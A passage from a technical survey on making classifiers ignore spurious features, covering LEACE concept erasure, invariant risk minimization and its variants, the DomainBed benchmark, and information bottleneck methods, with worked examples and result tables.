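The matrix *W* rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. *P* picks out the directions that covary with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and only the first has a different mean in the two groups. Setting the first number to its overall mean would remove that difference, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, which reduces the change to 0.36. To remove part of speech from BERT's representation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

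LEACE also reduced gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased representations. Although LEACE makes the average representations of women and men equal across all biographies, they can still differ within a profession such as nursing.

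### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear model may still recover the attribute. If a number in the representation is always 0 for women and is 1 or −1 equally often for men, its mean is 0 in both groups, but its square is always 0 for women and 1 for men.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information about an attribute remains after erasure. They applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the information to hide. A linear classifier tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

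He and colleagues study privacy, but their medical example is also a known shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, by inserting a chest tube, and classifiers can learn to look for the tube. In the study's 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, and LEACE makes these two averages equal. If the 1-point gap between diagnoses stays the same with and without a tube, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than other images with the same diagnosis.

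He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. When the label and the attribute correlate, a representation that still predicts the label linearly can't have equal means across attribute groups both overall and within each class. Their alternative equalizes the means only within each class, making it a linear counterpart of Wen and colleagues' conditioned adversary. The table compares AUCs for representations from an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

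| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing within each diagnosis hid the tube about as well as LEACE did and avoided three quarters of the loss in linear accuracy, but neither method hid it completely. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly correlated, the advantage was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A third method, which subtracts the overall average difference between images with and without a tube, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis than before erasure.

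### Encoding and use

The attribute may remain in the representation even when the adversary fails to predict it. The adversary may be too simple or lag behind an encoder that keeps changing. Even an adversary that is usually wrong doesn't show that the attribute is gone, since a new classifier could learn to reverse its answers. To check whether the attribute remains, developers therefore need to train new classifiers of several kinds on the finished representation.

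Müller and Berens ran such a check in their benchmark of medical imaging methods. The tasks were to classify digits as low or high, detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans. The spurious attributes were, respectively, the thickness of the digits, the patient's sex and an artificial noise pattern. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images.

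Besides adversarial training, they tested methods that split the representation into a part *z*₁ that predicts the label and a part *z*₂ that predicts the attribute. These methods minimize

$$L_{\text{label}}(z_1) + L_{\text{attribute}}(z_2) + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

up to a constant factor on the first two terms, where *D* measures the dependence between the two parts. One choice is distance correlation, which compares the distances between examples in *z*₁ with those in *z*₂ and is zero only if the parts are independent. Another is a neural network's estimate of their mutual information. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distributions of the two parts.

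Each cell of the table gives the AUC for the label when the correlation is reversed, followed by how often a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the attribute from the part of the representation used for the label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88, 80% | 0.46, 85% | 0.74, 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97, 84% | 0.84, 67% | 0.90, 80% |
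| Adversary | 0.96, 59% | 0.64, 69% | 0.93, 76% |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.96, 55% | 0.72, 61% | 0.92, 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92, 64% | 0.49, 76% | 0.88, 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98, 52% | 0.85, 54% | 0.98, 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.98, 48% | 0.85, 52% | 0.97, 53% |
| Mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97, 98% | 0.77, 60% | 0.93, 96% |

Adversarial training left the attribute recoverable well above chance on all three datasets. On the chest X-rays, it also did much worse than rebalancing, and adding rebalancing improved its results. This is expected, because fully removing an attribute conflicts with predicting a label that is correlated with it.

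A model can encode an attribute without relying on it, as the digit results show. After rebalancing, thickness was slightly easier to recover than after ordinary training, yet the AUC with the correlation reversed rose from 0.88 to 0.97. With both mean discrepancy and rebalancing, thickness was recoverable 98% of the time and the AUC was just as high. Last-layer retraining also depends on this difference between encoding an attribute and using it.

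To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change or erase it and see what happens to the output. Previous work had found that linear classifiers read parts of speech most easily from BERT's earlier layers. But when *LEACE* erased this information from one layer at a time, erasing it from layer 11, near the end, damaged BERT's predictions the most. *LEACE* also erased it from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect, so the model depended on part-of-speech information.

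An attribute that a model encodes but doesn't use can still cause trouble if someone later trains a new classifier on the representation, as the refitted profession classifier showed. If the model will not change, the benchmark gives less reason to do more than rebalancing. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01 on the digits and the X-rays, but by 0.08 on the retinal scans. Training on the X-rays took 3 minutes with distance correlation, 2 with rebalancing alone and 52 with the mutual information method. The benchmark used very small representations, with two numbers for the label and two for the attribute.

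## Penalties for features whose meaning changes between environments

A developer who can't name the spurious attribute may still know which environment each training example came from, such as a hospital, camera location or country. A correlation that is stronger in one environment than in another may well disappear in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training method called invariant risk minimization (IRM) on this idea. It looks for a representation for which the same final predictor is best in every training environment.

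In one version of the cow example, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 90% in the other. The best prediction from the background alone therefore differs between the environments, unlike the best prediction from the animal's shape.

### One stable relation among three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the method with the example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

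The noise variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the weights of the best linear predictor of Y in each environment.

| Inputs | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. It is much less accurate in training, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the predictor that uses both inputs. But if something in a new environment held X₂ at 100 while σ² was 10, a regression fitted to the pooled training data, with weights of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂, would have an error of about 8,800, while the predictor that uses only X₁ would still have an error of 10.

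Arjovsky and colleagues want the predictor with the smallest loss in the worst possible environment, including environments missing from training. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the training environment with the higher loss, doesn't achieve this. Any mixture of the two environments behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Matching feature distributions across environments also fails, because the variance of X₁ differs between them.

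### From the definition to a penalty

Let Φ be the function that turns an input into a representation, *w* the last layer, and *R*ᵉ the average loss in environment *e*. The full IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

Checking one candidate Φ means finding the best last layer for it in every environment, which makes this a two-level optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize.

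An obvious penalty, the squared distance between *w* and the best last layer in each environment, behaves badly when the representation has almost removed a feature. Suppose the representation is (X₁, *c*X₂) and *w* is (1, 0), which ignores the second number. If *c* is exactly 0, the distance is 0. With σ² = 10 and *c* = 0.01, the best last layer multiplies the second number by 91 to undo the shrinking, so the squared distance is about 8,300. At *c* = 100 it is only 0.83. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore make X₂ more prominent in the representation.

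A better penalty measures how far *w* is from satisfying the equation that defines the best last layer. For least squares, that equation is E[ΦΦᵀ]*w* = E[Φ*Y*], and the penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two sides. In the example, the penalty equals *c*²σ⁴, which is 0.01 when *c* is 0.01 and falls smoothly to 0 as *c* approaches 0.

Rescaling can still shrink the penalty without changing any predictions. For example, dividing the representation Φ by 1,000 and multiplying *w* by 1,000 makes the penalty a million times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing *w* and training only Φ. Fixing *w* doesn't restrict the model's predictions, because Φ can adapt to any nonzero value. They also proved that for linear models *w* can be a single number, so they set it to 1, which makes Φ the whole model.

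With a single number, the difference between the two sides of the equation is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to *w*. That derivative exists for other losses as well, such as cross-entropy, which gives the practical method, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

The penalty measures how quickly the loss in an environment would change if all the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the loss.

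For a model *a*X₁ + *b*X₂, the derivative is proportional to

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b)$$

Many pairs of weights make this zero in one environment, but it is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only when *b* is 0 and *a* is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, the ordinary loss is lower at *a* = 1, so two environments are enough to find the stable rule.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear models, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a representation of 10 independent numbers, it requires about 100 environments. They had no proof for nonlinear networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

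### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Arjovsky and colleagues prepared each image in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label in 25% of cases, so that a perfect reader of digits would be right 75% of the time.
3. Colour the digit red or green so that colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

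So colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, and the best in-distribution rule relies on colour. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

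The penalty works here because the right degree of confidence in colour differs between the training environments. A model that used colour alone would learn to be 85% confident, too confident in one environment and not confident enough in the other. However, its penalty is only about 0.0075 per environment, while its total loss is 0.28 lower than the best shape rule's. The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed about 19 for the shape rule to score better.

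The comparison is biased towards IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. The result shows that IRMv1 can find the shape rule, but a developer without test data would not know which settings to use.

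### Penalizing unequal losses

Later methods keep the idea and change the penalty. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, list several of them, including one that Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020 and that researchers call V-REx. It penalizes the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big)$$

V-REx suits the coloured digits, where a colour rule has an error rate of 20% in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a shape rule has 25% in both. It doesn't suit the example with three variables, where the stable rule has losses of 10 and 20 and the pooled regression has losses of 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled regression's losses are both lower and closer together, so it scores better than the stable rule under V-REx at every value of λ. V-REx needs the task to be about equally hard in every environment, a condition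 that IRM is designed to avoid.

### More changing features than environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed IRM on the data model described earlier, in which the label determines both the core features and a set of "environmental features" whose averages change between environments. They assumed unlimited data, so that any failure would come from the objective itself. Suppose the input is a linear function of these features. If there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM's best solution uses only the core features. With fewer environments, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the core features alone.

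For example, suppose a picture's background has two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with a variance of 1. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, their averages are 3*y* and *y* in one training environment, and *y* and 3*y* in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has an average of 4*y* and the same variance in both environments, so the same last layer is best for the sum in both.

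A model that used only this sum would be right 99.8% of the time in training, compared with 84% for a model that used only a core feature with an average of *y* and a variance of 1. IRM would therefore favor the background. If both averages became −*y* in a new environment, the model based on the sum would be right only 8% of the time. A third training environment would expose the problem unless its two averages also added up to 4*y*.

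In general, each new environment removes one such combination. Photographs may have thousands of changing features, and developers rarely have thousands of environments.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that incurs almost no penalty and still fails. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each training environment, making the balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples. The model uses only core features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained model would. With 1,000 environmental features, and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times the average squared distance from the centre, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside.

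Nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment fall outside the balls, so the model classifies them as an ordinarily trained model would. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that similar results hold for V-REx and other alternatives. They conclude that IRM can guarantee success only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training should also do well.

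The nonlinear theorem proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorize where each one lies. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially. Ahuja and colleagues have also combined the penalty with compression of the representation.

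### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem that adding environments doesn't solve. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, each indicating a label of +1 or −1. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. With squared error, the ideal output for a group of images is the group's average label. The table gives these averages for images whose shape indicates +1, and the outputs of three models. As λ grows, IRMv1's outputs approach those in the last row.

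| | Colour also indicates +1 | Colour indicates −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label, first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Average label, second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Output of ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Output under the full definition of IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Output under the practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The full definition requires that when several images receive the same output, that output is the best one for them in both environments. Apart from a model that always outputs 0, only the rule based on shape meets this requirement. The practical penalty measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. In the last row, the output is too high in both environments when colour agrees with shape and too low in both when it disagrees. These errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero even though the model relies on colour more than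 an ordinarily trained model does.

In a test environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the losses are 0.18 for the full definition, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical penalty. Adding more training environments doesn't change this as long as colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. The damage is limited in this example because all three models choose the class that shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence.

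Neural networks trained on coloured images showed a weaker form of the effect. IRMv1 did clearly better than ordinary training in Arjovsky and colleagues' original setting, where the practical penalty and the full definition lead to the same rule. In the new setting, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 did worse relative to ordinary training when the network processed shape and colour separately.

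Small samples cause another problem. When shape predicts the label correctly exactly 75% of the time in each of three environments, both the full definition and its one-number version find the shape rule. Kamath and colleagues then changed the frequencies slightly, as random sampling would, to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. The one-number version's only solution was then to output 0 for every image. IRMv1 tolerates small differences if λ is moderate, but a very large λ pushes it towards the same useless solution. A developer therefore needs a λ large enough to discourage the shortcut but not too large for the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

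Even under its full definition, IRM can select the wrong rule when several rules are stable. In another of their examples, two features each have a fixed relation to the label. The first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second gives a loss that varies around 0.47. If the second has a lower loss in the training environments, IRM selects it and does worse in other environments.

### DomainBed

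The theory does not establish how well such methods perform on ordinary image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a test suite, DomainBed, to measure this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It includes ordinary training, IRM, V-REx, group DRO and several methods that match feature distributions. Its seven datasets include coloured digits, rotated digits, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, and collections that mix photographs with sketches or cartoons.

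For each dataset, the researchers held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and compared three ways of choosing among the 20 resulting models. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Data for choosing the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary / IRM / V-REx | All seven datasets: ordinary / IRM / V-REx |
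|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 51.5% / 52.0% / 51.8% | 66.6% / 65.4% / 65.6% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 36.7% / 40.3% / 36.9% | 63.2% / 62.0% / 60.6% |
| Examples from the test environment | 57.8% / 67.7% / 67.0% | 68.7% / 66.9% / 68.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM and V-REx were clearly ahead only when the researchers used data from the test environment to choose the settings. This is expected because, on held-out examples from the training environments, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule at most 75%. A developer who chooses models by that score will discard the better, shape-based model even if IRM has found it.

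Across all seven datasets, ordinary training did slightly better than IRM and V-REx however the researchers chose the settings. Most of IRM's deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, a large collection where it scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%. In the paper's table, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features, beat ordinary training by 1.8 points when the researchers left out one training environment at a time, although the text states that no method led by more than one point on average. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

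The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points on average. Some earlier papers had compared a new method with results from a weaker network, which may explain part of their reported gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

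A direct measure of invariance might help with that choice, but Tang and Liu say researchers have not agreed on one. Their own measure, CRIC, compares average predictions across environments after reweighting the inputs to make the environments comparable. Ordinary training scores 1 and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0. A representation that is the same for every input also scores 0, so a developer would also have to consider accuracy.

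### Are these the right tests?

In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environment in the other six datasets changes what the images look like but, unlike in the coloured digits, probably not how they relate to their labels. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". IRM penalizes features whose relation to the label changes, so the penalty may have little effect on these datasets. They are a fair test of whether IRM helps with a change of style, but a weaker test of whether it removes shortcuts.

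Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the datasets are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few, and it is unclear why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify them. They suggest using medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities instead, and caution that their negative result applies only to the setting they tested. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, contrasts the DomainBed results with toy problems such as coloured digits, on which most of the specialized methods beat ordinary training.

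Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this result. When people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is much the same in every environment, and a flexible enough model can fit it in all of them at once. They expected ordinary training to do well in these cases, given enough data. They saw more need for IRM when the label comes from something other than the image, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

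### Planted shortcuts in text

Newer evidence from text classification supports the defence that IRM needs suitable environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to recognize helpful book reviews, news topics and film genres. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- They inserted words that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.
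- They let a hidden variable influence the label and inserted words that revealed that variable with an error rate of 1% or 10%.
- They discarded examples until a feature such as the length of a film description matched the label in 70% or 90% of those that remained.

At test time they reversed each correlation completely. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and then for IRMv1.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
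|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on in-distribution tests. Even a small difference between the two training environments often helped, and larger differences tended to help more. When the environments don't differ, IRMv1 has nothing to detect and does no better than ordinary training.

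A more natural test was to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. Gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and this correlation was reversed at test time. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

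The gains were much smaller when the language model had already learned a meaning for the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues added the name Morgan Freeman mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones. On reviews with a misleading name, a strong penalty (λ = 100) raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%, and overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but reduced the reliance on names less.

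These experiments favour IRM in three ways. The researchers built the environments around the shortcut they wanted to remove. They froze the language model and trained only a linear layer, which avoids the flexibility that Rosenfeld and colleagues exploited in their nonlinear example. They also chose λ by accuracy on out-of-distribution data, an advantage IRM also had in the original digit experiment.

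The results of that search are also less consistent than the main results. The paper states that every value of λ tested beat ordinary training, but in its table for the hidden common cause, ordinary training does better at every value. The table averages over several strengths of the correlation, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

Naturally occurring environments have been less helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues, who found little benefit when they treated the genres of text in MNLI as environments. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. But a developer who knows the bias well enough to do this could often use one of the methods for labelled attributes instead. Tang and Liu mention another approach, which automatically splits the data to maximize the IRM penalty.

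IRM can penalize a core feature when label frequencies differ between environments, even if those environments expose the shortcut. In the pneumonia data, the disease was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, at both hospitals. A patient with that shadow then has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at NIH. Because the best prediction from the shadow differs between the hospitals, IRM would penalize its use. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes balanced in every environment. A developer with hospital data would have to resample the images first, or adjust the predictions for how common the disease is at each hospital.

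## Bottlenecks that limit what the model can use

A developer who knows neither the spurious attribute nor the environments can still limit how much information the representation holds, and hope that the network drops the nuisance features. The idea comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They sought to compress a signal into a short code that keeps as much information as possible about a second variable, which the researcher chooses. For a speech recording, that variable could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice makes different parts of the sound relevant.

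### The objective and its trainable form

In classification, the second variable is the label *Y*. If *Z* is the representation of the input *X*, the objective is

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The first term is the information that the representation gives about the label. The second penalizes all the information that the representation retains about the input, relevant or not, and β sets the penalty per bit.

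Both terms depend on the distribution of all possible inputs, so a network usually can't compute them. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that it can compute. Their encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each image and draws the representation *z* at random from the normal distribution with those values. Training minimizes

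$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z|x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n|z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big)$$

Here *q* is a decoder that predicts the label from *z*, so the first term is the usual cross-entropy. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). In the second term, *r* is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for one image is from *r*, and its average over images is at least I(Z;X).

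For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a divergence of 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image give a divergence of zero, but the number is then pure noise. Because training penalizes divergence, it turns a number into noise unless the number improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

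On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the test error from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001. The error rose steeply once β passed about 0.01, because the representation then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the upper bound on I(Z;X) was between 10 and 100 bits. The true value of I(Z;X) may be lower, but a bound that high still allows the representation to keep a spurious attribute such as red or green ink, which takes only one bit.

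### What compression removes

If the clouds in the photographs of cows and camels vary independently of the animal, storing them takes bits but gives no information about the label, so compression removes them. A spurious attribute does give information about the label, so whether compression removes it depends on how much information it gives compared with the core feature.

The comparison is easiest with a code that has only two codewords. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that the information in a code is at most the logarithm of the number of codewords, which is 1 bit here. The table shows how much information one two-valued feature provides about two equally common labels.

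| Data | Core feature | Spurious attribute | Better one-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | right 100% of the time, 1 bit | right 90% of the time, 0.53 bits | core feature |
| Coloured digits with noisy labels | right 75% of the time, 0.19 bits | right 85% of the time, 0.39 bits | spurious attribute |

If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the animal and the background would each give 1 bit of information about the label, and the objective would have the same value whichever one the model used.

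A larger code does not fix the reliance on colour, because once the code contains the colour, adding the shape takes about 0.9 more bits and gives only 0.1 bits more about the label. Stronger compression therefore tends to remove the shape before the colour. Colour has this advantage because it follows the final label, including the errors, and not just because the labels are noisy. If colour instead followed the digit's true class 85% of the time, it would match the final label only 67.5% of the time, and shape would be the better predictor.

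The penalty also depends on how much information a feature carries, not on how hard the feature is to compute. It is the same for a one-bit "cow" code whether the network gets that code from the animal's outline or from the green of the grass, so it does not directly counteract the preference for available features. Memorization is also a problem, because a network that uses the background and memorizes the exceptions can produce the same code for every training image as a network that recognizes the animal. The two networks then get the same score on the training data, even in the first row of the table.

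### Compression together with invariance

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes features whose relation to the label changes between environments, has a gap that compression can fill. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show this with two features that are each 0 or 1. The core feature *x*꜀ equals the label, while the background *x*ₛ matches it with a probability that varies between environments. The classifier answers 1 if

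$$w_c x_c + w_s x_s > \tfrac{1}{2}(w_c + w_s)$$

Every classifier with *w*꜀ greater than |*w*ₛ| gets all the training examples right, so each is the best possible in every environment and satisfies IRM's constraint, however many environments there are.

With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75, and the classifier is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. If the background takes the value 2 in a new environment, perhaps because the sand is brighter than any in training, an image with *x*꜀ = 0 gets a score of 1, and the classifier labels it wrongly.

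Compression would favour using only the core feature here. If the background matches the label 90% of the time, a representation that contains both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits. The core feature alone has 1 bit and still allows perfect predictions.

But compression can also favour the wrong rule, as it did with the noisy digits. In another of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label depends on whether two core features differ, with some random errors. A single spurious feature matches the label more often than this rule does. The two core features take 2 bits and the spurious one takes 1, so compression favours the spurious feature. IRM excludes that feature because its reliability changes between environments.

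Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a third term, γ Var(Φ), to the loss and penalty of IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. They penalize variance in place of entropy, which is hard to compute. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so reducing the variance lowers the upper bound on the entropy. When applied to the model's output, the term closely resembles spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared outputs that counteracts gradient starvation, so some of its benefit may come from discouraging large margins.

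Their analysis of training speed fits that explanation. In the two-feature example, where the background predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the variance penalty reduced the background's weight to at most 0.1% of the core feature's weight, compared with at least 9% after the same training time without the penalty.

The proof that compression works when the core features contain all the available information about the label assumes a linear model and three further conditions:

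1. The core features determine the label by a flat boundary, apart from random errors that are equally common in every environment and unrelated to the features.
2. The core features are bounded and never lie on the boundary, and new environments contain only core feature values that also occur in training.
3. In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus bounded noise with a mean of zero.

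Under these conditions, compression succeeds even without the IRM penalty, and the spurious features may take any values in a new environment. Ahuja and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee success if the core features can also take new values, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well. When the core features contain only part of the information, their guarantee covers linear regression and requires more than twice as many environments as inputs.

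A developer rarely knows which of these cases applies, which is the argument for using both penalties. The table gives test accuracy.

| Data | Ordinary training | Compression | IRMv1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour follows the noisy label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, shape contains all the information | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
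| Objects from the COCO image collection | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

On the digits, the combination matched the better of the two penalties each time. In the first row, the large gain from compression alone only reaches 50%, which is what guessing would achieve with two classes. On the photographs, compression alone did better than the combination.

The combination was also less reliable in experiments than in theory. In a synthetic version of the cow and camel problem, compression alone and the combination both had 0% error with three environments. With six, compression alone had 2% error and the combination had 43%. The theorem describes the exact solutions of an ideal objective, whereas the experiments used approximate penalties whose weights the researchers had to tune.

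### Compression in policies trained by reward

Early in training, a reinforcement learning agent has seen only a few situations, most of them close to where it starts, so accidental correlations are common. To address this, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) added Alemi and colleagues' penalty to a standard actor-critic algorithm in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, replacing the label with the action.

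In this setting, the random draw of *z* can lead the agent into a bad action that ends the episode early, and it makes the critic's estimates erratic. Igl and colleagues therefore switch this noise off when the agent acts and when the critic estimates future reward. They update the policy with a mixture of two gradients, one computed with the noise and one without, and call the full method IBAC-SNI.

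In a grid world where the agent has to pass through a random sequence of rooms, agents trained with IBAC-SNI solved 43% of the layouts with two rooms and 21% of those with three. Agents without the bottleneck solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In CoinRun, agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. IBAC-SNI clearly beat a strong baseline there, while dropout and batch normalization, both common regularization methods, made the baseline worse.

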